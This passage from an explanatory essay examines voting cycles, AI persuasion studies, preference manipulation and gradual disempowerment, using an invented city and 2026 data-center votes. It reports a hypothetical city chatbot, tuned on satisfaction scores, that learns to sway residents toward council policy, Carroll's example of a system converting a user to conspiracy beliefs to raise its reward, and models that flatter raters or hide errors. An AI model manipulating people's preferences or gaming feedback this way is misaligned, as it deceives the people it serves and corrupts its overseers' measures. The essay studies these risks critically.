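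Developers can also train a model without assuming that raters have a consistent collective ranking. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes *Nash learning from human feedback*, which treats training as a game between two models, each trained to give the answer raters prefer. In Mishra's example of a cycle, answer 1 beats answer 2 by 55 percent to 45, answer 2 beats answer 3 by 75 to 25, and answer 3 beats answer 1 by 70 to 30. The solution is a model that gives answer 1 50 percent of the time, answer 2 40 percent and answer 3 10 percent. No rival model could do better than break even against it. If a rival always gave answer 1, answer 2 would lose by 10 points and answer 3 would win by 40, but the model would give answer 2 four times as often, so the losses and wins would cancel.

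This is a reasonable way to run a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times. It is less attractive for a council deciding what to build on an empty site, because the council can build there only once and would have to choose by lottery. The method handles a cycle in majority preferences, but it doesn't identify a collective preference.

### Why rare cycles could still matter

Even if cycles were very rare, Ingham doesn't think this would settle the dispute. To define the right way for policy to respond to citizens, a theorist must consider preferences that citizens don't have now, and some of those form cycles. Ingham reports that any definition that covers these cases must allow at least one of three faults: the government treats citizens unequally, it sometimes picks a policy that everyone thinks is worse than another, or it sometimes drops one policy for another just after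 the first has gained support against the second.

The last fault is the least obvious. Suppose 300 residents change their rankings as follows:

| Ranking | Residents before | Residents after |
|---|---|---|
| Flats, market, park | 100 | 0 |
| Flats, park, market | 0 | 90 |
| Park, market, flats | 100 | 100 |
| Market, flats, park | 100 | 110 |

At first, the market beats each of its rivals by 200 votes to 100, so the city chooses the market. After the change, the majorities form a cycle: the market beats flats by 210 to 90, flats beat the park by 200 to 100, and the park beats the market by 190 to 110. If the city's rule for resolving this cycle picks flats, the city will switch from the market to flats just after the market gained ten votes against flats. There is a similar example for a rule that picks the market or the park.

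A populist could answer that a government needs to respond well only to changes in opinion that might really happen, just as a thermostat isn't faulty merely because it would melt in a furnace. This is a good answer for someone measuring whether policy follows opinion. It is weaker for someone who thinks people are free only if their government would carry out their will whatever they wanted, because that condition covers unlikely changes too.

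Ingham also thinks Riker drew the wrong political lesson. Suppose anyone may stand for office but only members of a privileged class do, and they all want the same policies, which everyone else opposes. Voters can remove any official, but only by electing another who will pursue those policies. On Riker's liberal view, nothing about this is undemocratic. Most people would disagree, but to explain what is wrong they would have to refer to what citizens want.

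He instead treats popular control as a power. If residents can vote on policies directly, any majority whose members act together can get the policy it wants. In the planning committee, any two members can decide what to build. Each of the three possible pairs has this power, though they can't all use it at once. This account doesn't require the committee to have a single will. Citizens can therefore have control through assemblies and referendums even when their preferences form a cycle.

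For the invented city, the question would be whether a majority of residents could stop the evictions if they acted together, for example by calling a binding referendum. This is more demanding than asking whether they could replace the council, since new councillors might act as the old ones did. Tenants and their supporters would need some way to find one another and agree on a proposal, or they couldn't use this power. Even then, it wouldn't protect tenants whom most residents wanted to evict.

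### Which claims about the public's wishes hold up

A cycle needs at least three options, so it can't undermine the claim that most residents would rather keep a tenant in her home than evict her. Wide agreement also rules out a cycle when there are only a few options, as the 90 percent standard did with the four ways of treating a tenant in arrears. With 100 options, however, a cycle could in principle consist entirely of 99 percent majorities.

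Claims about the public's complete ranking of many policies are much less secure, especially when the policies differ in several ways. Most residents of the city oppose the departure of its poorer tenants, and a yes-or-no vote could confirm this. But as a group they may still have no consistent ranking of the ways to prevent it. Whichever plan the council adopted, some majority might prefer another. A resident who says the council's choice of plan defied the public should therefore name the plan she thinks the public wanted, and check that a majority would prefer it to each of the other serious proposals, including the council's.

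## What happens when AI shapes the preferences it is judged by

A clear majority on a yes-or-no question gives the city a standard to meet, but the city's own systems may have helped produce that majority. Suppose 60 percent of residents oppose the fast planning approvals. The city runs a chatbot that answers questions about planning, and over a year it reduces opposition to 49 percent. The approvals continue and tenants keep leaving. An auditor comparing policy with opinion would no longer find the conflict that existed a year earlier.

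### How the circle works

Let xₜ stand for the city's policy in year *t*, pₜ for what residents want that year, and aₜ for everything the city's institutions do, including what they tell people. Then

pₜ₊₁ = f(pₜ, aₜ),

which means that next year's preferences depend on this year's preferences and on what the institutions did in the meantime. The auditor measures the gap between xₜ₊₁ and pₜ₊₁. The city can close it by moving the policy towards the residents or by moving the residents towards the policy, and the measurement comes out the same.

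| | City changes the policy | City changes minds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning approvals next year | Slow | Fast |
| Residents who oppose fast approvals | 60% | 49% |
| Does a majority oppose the policy in force? | No | No |

This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose the chatbot's developers adjust it using the satisfaction scores residents give at the end of each chat. Residents who feel reassured give higher scores, so the developers keep the versions that reassure people most. After a few rounds, the developers, who only wanted a helpful chatbot, have one that is good at defending the city's policies.

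Changing people's minds isn't wrong in itself. If the chatbot showed a resident good evidence that the approvals lower rents, her new opinion would be better founded than her old one, and a deliberative democrat would want the city to follow it. But the auditor's figures would be the same if the chatbot had never mentioned the tenants. Studies of responsiveness like Gilens and Page's also have this limit, because they take survey answers as given.

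### Older versions of the problem

The economist Joseph Schumpeter made a similar argument in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought that politicians and interest groups create most of what passes for the will of the people, using much the same methods as advertisers, and he called the result a "manufactured will". He therefore defined democracy as a competition between leaders for votes. This is close to Riker's liberal view, but Schumpeter's argument doesn't rely on cycles or voting rules, so it would apply even to a consistent majority if a campaign had produced it.

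People's preferences can also adjust without any campaign. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called such preferences *adaptive*, because people come to want less when they can't have more, usually without noticing. A tenant who had to move to the edge of the city may say after two years that she prefers it there. Elster distinguished adaptation from learning by asking whether the preference would reverse. The tenant had adapted if she would go back as soon as she could afford an inner-city flat, but she may have discovered that she likes the suburbs if she would stay even then.

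Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Preferences and Politics* (1991) that even a government that tries to stay neutral shapes its citizens' preferences. People tend to value something more if the law already gives it to them, so their preferences depend partly on the government's laws. Tenants who have never had a right to stay in their homes, for example, may not think to ask for one, even if tenants who have it consider it essential. Sunstein concluded that democracies need not treat existing preferences as fixed, and may act on what citizens collectively aspire to even when it conflicts with what they choose as consumers.

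The political theorist Lisa Disch goes further. She argues, most fully in *Making Constituencies* (2021), that representatives always help to form the groups and demands they claim to represent. The city's tenants might have thought of themselves as neighbours, pensioners or nurses until a union began to speak for them as tenants. If Disch is right, preferences that nobody has influenced don't exist, so we can't judge representatives by whether they follow them. She would ask instead whether people can question and reject the claims that others make on their behalf.

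These arguments are a serious problem for populists in Riker's sense, whose view requires a popular will that exists apart from the institutions reporting it. They also imply that any complaint against the chatbot has to be about how much influence it has, or what kind, and not just that it has influence.

### How far AI can move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study so far. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The chats covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group. In an earlier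 round of the experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

Tailoring arguments to each person added less than one point, although many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. Giving people a lot of information worked better. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o, so a landlords' association wouldn't need a big company's help to build something similar.

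The extra information was often less reliable. Fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the claims across all conversations as accurate, but nearly 30 percent were inaccurate under the combination of conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive. Yet a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

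AI can also change opinions about candidates, though these are harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to chat with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

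Researchers disagree about whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or personalised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the *Science* experiments, a chat was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message. The *Science* experiments are probably the better guide because they were much larger, although their participants were British and Argyle's were discussing American controversies.

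### AI against expert persuaders

A human campaigner might move opinions just as far. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing the persuasiveness of AI models and several groups of people. Each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals, of the kind found in opinion polls, without knowing whether they were typing to a human or a machine. The researchers then compared the change in participants' opinions with the change after a non-political chat.

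| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research, and a say in the issues | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
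| AI | Told to provide information | About 13 points |

The debaters had good reasons to try, including a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

The AI's advantage came from speed. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, and their sense that a partner had lied had almost no connection with how accurate the partner's claims were.

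AI also changed what people did with their money. Participants in another experiment received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. In follow-up surveys five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. This evidence suggests that one round of conversations would close the gap in the invented city for a while, but most of the opposition would return. Since a society is misaligned only when the gap lasts, the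 city would have to keep holding these conversations to avoid misalignment.

### Suggestions while people write

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, tested a form of AI influence that is harder to recognise than a chatbot arguing with people. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to favour one side. People who used it wrote posts that leaned towards that side, according to 500 independent judges, and so did their own answers in a later survey.

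In two further experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar effects on other social issues. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them made no difference.

In a public consultation, the same AI tool can affect both a resident's opinion and her report of it. If many residents use one assistant to write their objections, and it tends to suggest milder wording, the council will receive milder objections. Some residents will also mind the proposal less than they did before they started writing. Publishing every original response would guard against bad summaries, but it wouldn't reveal either effect.

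### Why elections may be harder to move

An 11-point rise in ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 can leave the share of opponents unchanged. Suppose the 60 percent of residents who oppose the approvals all rate them at 30, and a chatbot moves them all to 41. Sixty percent of residents still oppose the approvals. The 2026 experiments provide a better figure because they counted people who changed sides. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. At the AI's rate, about 38 percent of opponents in the city would need to have such a conversation to bring opposition down from 60 percent to 49.

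Getting voters to have these conversations would be difficult. The participants were paid volunteers, and the policy conversations in 2026 typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot. If 5 percent of an electorate did, and each moved by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points, and that shift would be down to 0.1 points after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same general point that how many people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is.

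In the experiments, each person also heard from only one AI, but a real voter may hear from rival campaigns, friends and the news, and some of their effects will cancel out. Nature Asia (2025) adds that people in the candidate experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results might differ in a real campaign. People who don't know this may be easier to persuade because they are less guarded, or harder to persuade because they pay less attention.

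Some of these limits don't apply to a city's official chatbot. Residents have to use it to renew a permit or ask about a claim, they come back often, and no rival chatbot takes part in the conversation. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If they do, and 40 percent of each effect lasts a month, then monthly conversations that each shift opinion by 11 points would eventually produce a total effect of about 18 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. If each point is one percent of residents, as in the original example, opposition would swing between 42 and 53 percent, and a poll's result would depend on the week it was taken. In practice, the effects would probably weaken as people got used to the arguments.

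The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about systems that people use every day than about a burst of AI campaigning before an election. But most of it comes from models that researchers told to persuade, and an assistant without that instruction might persuade people much less.

### Which preferences should count

An obvious remedy is to judge the city by preferences that its systems haven't distorted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this idea mathematically for an AI system that serves one person. Engineers usually describe what someone wants with a *reward function*, which scores each outcome. In the paper, this function changes with the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can affect.

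In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first showing and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later showing at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, three showings total 100, while leaving him alone totals 0. The system will therefore convert Bob if it has at least three turns, even though he didn't want it to and nobody told it to change his mind.

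The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a fault in each:

| Objective | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Satisfy people at each moment | Rewards making them easier to please, as with Bob |
| Satisfy the preferences they end up with | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Satisfy the preferences they started with | Locks those preferences in |
| Satisfy the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve on them, and can still reward influence |
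| Satisfy people at each moment, but never alter how their preferences develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Look only one step ahead | Makes the system less useful, and some influence works in one step |
| Satisfy one specially chosen set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
| Act only if every version of the person would prefer it to inaction | Often permits nothing |

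Carroll and his co-authors think the same mathematics could describe how a whole society's preferences change, but they leave this for later work. Still, the faults carry over fairly directly to the city.

**Preferences before the influence.** The city could hold a poll before it switches on the chatbot and judge itself by the result for the next ten years. The chatbot could not then affect that judgment by changing residents' minds. But if residents changed their minds because they learned that the approvals really did lower rents, the city would have to ignore that too. A poll taken just after a landlords' advertising campaign would also lock in the campaign's effects, and an earlier date would not avoid the problem, because people were already influencing one another then.

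People's earlier preferences can even justify an AI in influencing them. Carroll and his co-authors adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will hate it if an assistant motivates him to become one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and then keep him there. Similarly, residents who voted for tall buildings might be miserable living among them, but a city that judged itself by that vote would keep building them.

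Judging a policy by the preferences people hold afterwards makes every successful manipulation look like good government, even though people often understand a policy better once they have lived with it. Carroll and his co-authors see a similar fault in the usual way of training language models on human feedback. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a higher rating by flattering them or hiding what it got wrong. Asking the city's tenants afterwards would also run into the problem Elster described, because those who had stopped hoping for an inner-city home would no longer count as dissatisfied.

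One possible standard is **what people would want if they were well informed**, which would discount opinions that depend on misleading claims. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an ambitious version, and a deliberative poll is a practical one. In both cases, somebody has to decide what counts as being well informed. This is difficult because, in the persuasion experiments, the AI was most persuasive when it gave people a lot of information. A chatbot could tell residents many true things about the benefits of new flats and leave them better informed in one sense, but no better able to judge what would happen to the tenants. A deliberative poll deals with this by having opponents check the briefing materials, so it relies on a fair procedure as well as on information.

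**Limits on the means of influence.** The city could allow any change of mind that its systems bring about by acceptable methods. Weak limits don't achieve much:

- A ban on false claims would be worth having, but it would leave the chatbot free to choose among true ones. It might not work fully either. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary on the candidate experiments, warns that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides even when told to be truthful.
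- A label that says "written by AI" has so far not been found to make messages less persuasive.
- A limit on speed and length would remove the AI's advantage over expert debaters, but those debaters still moved people by nearly 10 points.

A strict limit would forbid the systems from influencing anyone's preferences. Influence would have to be measured against a baseline of inaction, and Sunstein's argument suggests that a government doesn't have one. The approvals affect what residents think is normal, and a chatbot that refused to discuss them would leave some residents with opinions they would have given up after a short conversation.

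The last objective in the table is cautious, but it seems to deserve the most attention from a public office. It would let the benefits system correct a mistaken payment, because residents would support the correction whether or not they had talked to the chatbot. It would not let the chatbot campaign for the approvals, because residents who still opposed them would object. If no action passed the test, an elected council could decide in public and answer for the decision. That wouldn't show that the council had followed the people's will, but residents would at least know who was trying to persuade them.

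### Changing who counts

The city could also close the gap without changing anyone's mind. Suppose it has 100,000 residents, of whom 60,000 oppose the approvals. Over six years, the policy hurts 20,000 poorer tenants, all of them opponents, and drives them out of the city. The 20,000 people who move into the new flats mostly like the approvals, and only 5,000 oppose them. Opposition falls to 45,000, or 45 percent, which gives the policy a majority.

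Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines tricks of this sort. (He is Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, not Steingrüber's co-author.) Anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's values must decide whose values count, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them. Each decision gives someone an opportunity, either when designers write the rules or once the system is running. Baum's examples include these:

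| Decision | Manipulating the design | Manipulating the result |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| What they value | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| How to combine their values | Gerrymander | – |

He uses "manipulation" to mean any action that changes society's combined values in favour of the person who takes it. This can include teaching ethics or campaigning to give women the vote, so some manipulations are good.

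Past violence has already changed whose values would be counted. Baum points out that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, many more people alive today would probably hold Indigenous views about nature and future generations. An AI system that gave equal weight to everyone now living would treat the results of that violence as a fair sample of human values. He also imagines a country that responds to a rival's powerful AI system by killing the rival's population, so that the system will follow the survivors' values. If people ever gave AI systems a vote, someone could also win without violence by making many copies of one system.

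Baum argues that society's combined values can't tell us which manipulations are acceptable, because the answer affects what those combined values are. For example, Swiss men voted in 1959 against letting women vote in national elections, then voted in favour in 1971. The 1959 result quite accurately reflected the wishes of the men who could vote at the time. A critic has to explain what was wrong with it by appealing to something other than those wishes, such as equality or the idea that everyone subject to a law should have a say in it.

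Democracies already outlaw the worst manipulations, such as murder and voter intimidation, and Baum accepts this as one ground for condemning them. But this gives no protection in a country whose laws permit them, and laws against murder don't stop rent rises from changing who lives in a city. He suggests combining people's values with a separate ethical standard, for instance by letting an AI system follow society's wishes only where this doesn't seriously reduce people's wellbeing. That would protect the tenants if the system's designers chose the right standard. If they chose badly, they could overrule everyone else, which the appeal to society's values was supposed to prevent.

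A simpler partial remedy for the city would be to count everyone who lived there when the approvals began, including the 20,000 tenants who left. That would restore the 60 percent majority against the policy. Newcomers would reasonably object that they live there now, so an auditor should also report the figure for current residents.

### How much of this is new

Parties, newspapers and broadcasters shaped opinion long before chatbots existed. Between 1996 and 2000, Fox News, a conservative television channel, reached some American towns but not others. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that had the channel. This effect is much smaller than those in the AI experiments, but it was measured in real elections and across all voters, including those who never watched. No study has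 yet shown this kind of effect for AI persuasion.

Governments tried to shape the preferences they were judged by long before AI. Any government that defends its policies in public is trying to bring public opinion closer to them, and voters expect it to. If that made public opinion worthless as a standard, it would have been worthless since the first elections.

AI changes who can answer back. Opponents can quote a minister's misleading speech the next day, but they don't see the slightly different arguments a chatbot may give ten thousand residents in private. Small campaigns can also afford chatbots, which could help tenants as well as landlords. Hackenburg and colleagues think the technology could equally increase the power of the companies that build the best models, because these companies can decide which positions their models will argue for.

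In the invented city, one supplier's AI could campaign for fast approvals, grant them, and write the official summary of what residents think about them. A newspaper may do the first, but not the other two. The council can keep these jobs separate, so that nobody uses public approval of a policy to train or reward a system that talks to the public about it.

The council could also measure the chatbot's influence by randomly assigning some residents to one that provides the same services but doesn't discuss planning policy, then polling both groups. If 60 percent of those residents opposed the approvals, compared with 49 percent of everyone else, the regular chatbot would have lowered opposition by about 11 points. The comparison would understate its effect if residents repeated its arguments to their neighbours. It also wouldn't show whether the chatbot had informed or misled people, so someone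 who disagreed with the city would still need to read what it had been telling them.

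## Whether decisions can drift from citizens while elections continue

A city that uses a chatbot to win residents over still needs their approval, but a government might also stop needing its citizens' approval. Its decisions could then move steadily away from what citizens want, even while elections take place on time, courts hear appeals and offices publish their reasons.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that decisions could drift from citizens while elections continue, as AI takes over work that people now do for the state. On their account, citizens influence a government openly when they vote, protest or answer a consultation, but they also influence it because it can't raise taxes, fight wars or run offices without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this hidden influence may be more important, and that people overlook it because no society has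 ever been without it.

### Why governments have needed their citizens

Most governments get much of their money from people who work, which gives them a reason to keep those people healthy, educated and productive. They recruit soldiers and police from the same population, and these recruits can refuse to act against it. They also rely on most people obeying the law voluntarily, and on officials who apply it with some discretion. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive largely because they depended on their citizens in these ways.

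The invented city's council once had a similar reason to look after poorer tenants. They cleaned the hospital and processed the council's paperwork, so it needed them to live nearby. If software and machines take over those jobs, the tenants will still be able to vote, but the council will have one less reason to care whether they stay.

AI could weaken each kind of dependence across a whole country. Taxes on AI companies' profits could replace taxes on wages, autonomous weapons and surveillance could replace soldiers and police, and software could replace many officials. This could happen without anyone planning it, because governments would want to keep up with rival states, save money and reduce bribery.

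Citizens of a country run partly by AI could still vote, but their representatives might rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what existing law means. Representatives would also have less to fear from ignoring the public, because a strike by people whose work nobody needs would put little pressure on the government. The blogger Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, rejects much of what people say about democratic AI but shares this worry. He thinks democracy may have depended on an economy in which most people's work was valuable.

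### The comparison with oil-rich states

Some governments already get most of their income from outside sources, such as oil revenue, rather than from their citizens' work. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani described these *rentier states* in 1987. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government spending, and the government can use the oil money to keep powerful families and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect.

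There is some evidence for the effect of oil. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in wealth and religion. But oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over periods reaching back to 1800 and found that they didn't generally become less democratic as their oil income rose. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only around 1980, after many governments had taken control of oil from foreign companies and started keeping more of the money.

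If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that owned the AI systems would resemble an oil state. One that instead taxed a few large AI companies would depend on them for revenue, and might listen to them more than to its citizens.

Norway is a counterexample to the claim that oil wealth erodes democracy. It was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and remains one, and it still taxes its people heavily. The evidence on oil mostly concerns whether autocrats stay in power, so it gives weaker support to the claim that established democracies will decay. But oil replaces only taxes. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, and AI might eventually do those jobs too. The comparison with oil makes it plausible that AI could weaken democracies, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

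### When human judgement looks like a delay

Officials might also remove people from decisions because human review takes time. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen in a future where AI systems can do most intellectual work. The systems draw attention to urgent and emotional problems, and human review looks slow compared with their instant recommendations. Institutions then cut the review, so fewer people learn how to do it. Eventually nobody can challenge the recommendations, although representatives still vote to approve them.

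The city's benefits office could have sensible reasons for taking the first steps. Suppose a caseworker's review of the software's decisions costs £15 per claim and changes three decisions in every hundred. Each correction then costs £500, so a manager with a tight budget might have caseworkers review only a small sample. Five years later, most of the experienced caseworkers have left. If the software then starts making more mistakes, the office has too few people who would recognise them.

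In Sahoo's simulations, ordinary safeguards such as a right to contest decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data on real governments. Sahoo treats the removal of human judgement as the rational result of institutional incentives, which seems too strong. Democracies have kept jury trials and second legislative chambers for centuries, although both are slow and expensive. He proposes more institutions like these: protected budgets for long-term work, and a rule that people must deliberate on some major decisions even when a machine would be faster.

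### Whether voters would stop the drift

Riker's veto is one reply to Kulveit and Sahoo. Politicians have to win elections whether or not they need anyone's labour, so residents who dislike what the benefits office has become can elect a council that promises to rehire the caseworkers.

The difficulty is that voters choose between parties, not policies. A puzzle known as Ostrogorski's paradox, after the political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the Growth Party supports fast planning approvals, automated benefits and the sale of a public car park, while the Residents' Party opposes all three. Everyone votes for the party she agrees with on most of the issues:

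| Share of residents | Fast approvals | Automated benefits | Car park sale | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | For | For | Against | Growth |
| 20% | For | Against | For | Growth |
| 20% | Against | For | For | Growth |
| 40% | Against | Against | Against | Residents |

The Growth Party wins with 60 percent of the vote, although 60 percent of residents oppose each of its policies. The election is fair, voters can remove the council next time, and the council fully controls its software. So a society can pass even demanding procedural tests while a majority opposes each of its policies. Elections might never reveal this, though a referendum on each policy would.

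Proceduralists have a good reply to the earlier examples, in which officials approve whatever the software recommends. The tests of authorisation, reasons and contestation require that someone can change a decision. If the council has no practical way to reject a recommendation, its vote authorises nothing, and the society fails the test of authorisation. To check this, though, an auditor needs to know whether decisions change when citizens or their representatives want them to, not only whether the meetings and votes took place.

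Texas provided a small example in 2026. Governor Greg Abbott said the state would stop issuing new permits for data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The state then shut down its automatic permit system. For a while, the state was not doing what its governor had announced, but an outside group noticed and officials still had the power to switch the system off.

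### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Town votes on data centers became the main way American voters could express a view about AI. Several polls asked people about having a data center nearby. The results in the table come from Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026), Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), and Nazzaro and Frazin.

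| Poll | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 71% opposed an AI data center in their area | Washington Examiner |
| National survey of 1,000 adults, August | 65% opposed one in their community | Talking Points Memo |
| Pew Research Center | 6 in 10 would be uncomfortable with a new one in their area | FOX 2 Detroit |
| Ohio Northern University, October | 55% of Ohio adults opposed one in their community | FOX 2 Detroit |
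| NBC News exit poll, November | 76% opposed a new one in their community | Nazzaro and Frazin |

In the August survey, 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans were opposed. A Politico/Public First poll that asked about a data center within three miles of people's homes found less opposition, with 41 percent opposed, 24 percent in favor and the rest taking neither side. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that 53 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters were opposed, compared with 33 percent of Trump voters. The wording affects how large the opposition looks, but opponents outnumber supporters in both polls.

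The opposition was also fairly new. When Politico asked the same question in January, 37 percent supported a nearby data center and 28 percent opposed it. A populist who claims a lasting gap between policy and opinion would therefore have to show that majority opposition persists.

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, according to Pew surveys cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to regulate AI, but they don't agree on how it should do so or whom to trust with the job.

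### What governments did

The federal government, by contrast, largely supported building data centers. In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for their rapid construction. He later said that communities that rejected them would become "backwards and poor".

Congress had done little to regulate AI under the Democrats either. Hickok and Rotenberg, who campaign for stronger rules, write that bipartisan bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all stalled while Chuck Schumer led the Senate. Schumer held nine closed-door forums on AI. Proceduralists could object to these forums whatever policy resulted, because the public couldn't examine the reasons for it.

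States and towns did more, though not always in the same direction. Many states passed AI laws with support from both parties, while Colorado repealed and replaced its AI law. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums on data centers before the November vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

### What voters did in November

On 3 November, voters backed limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 measures in favour of them. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, the eleven proposed bans passed with an average of about 73 percent of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21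 Local Ballot Measures*.

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers by two to one and also recalled three commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

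It is less clear how far AI decided those larger races. In the NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the things that drove votes in his firm's post-election poll, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

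Both figures could be true of the same voters. A voter may call the cost of living, health care and data centers all major factors, but name the cost of living when a pollster asks for the main one. Of 100 voters, 56 could call AI a major factor while only one puts it first. The exit poll is the better guide to how many people care about AI. Buchanan's better shows how many would change their vote because of it, which would matter more to a party that wanted to ignore public opinion on AI.

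Ostrogorski's problem also occurred in the 2026 elections. Most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Their votes for Congress revealed little about their views on data centers, whereas a ballot measure let them vote on that question alone.

### One will or several

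The local votes are good evidence for the populist view. Each was a choice between two options, most produced large majorities, and the results mostly matched the polls. It is hard to argue that voters in Sunbury, Ohio, had no collective preference about a ban they passed with 79 percent of the vote.

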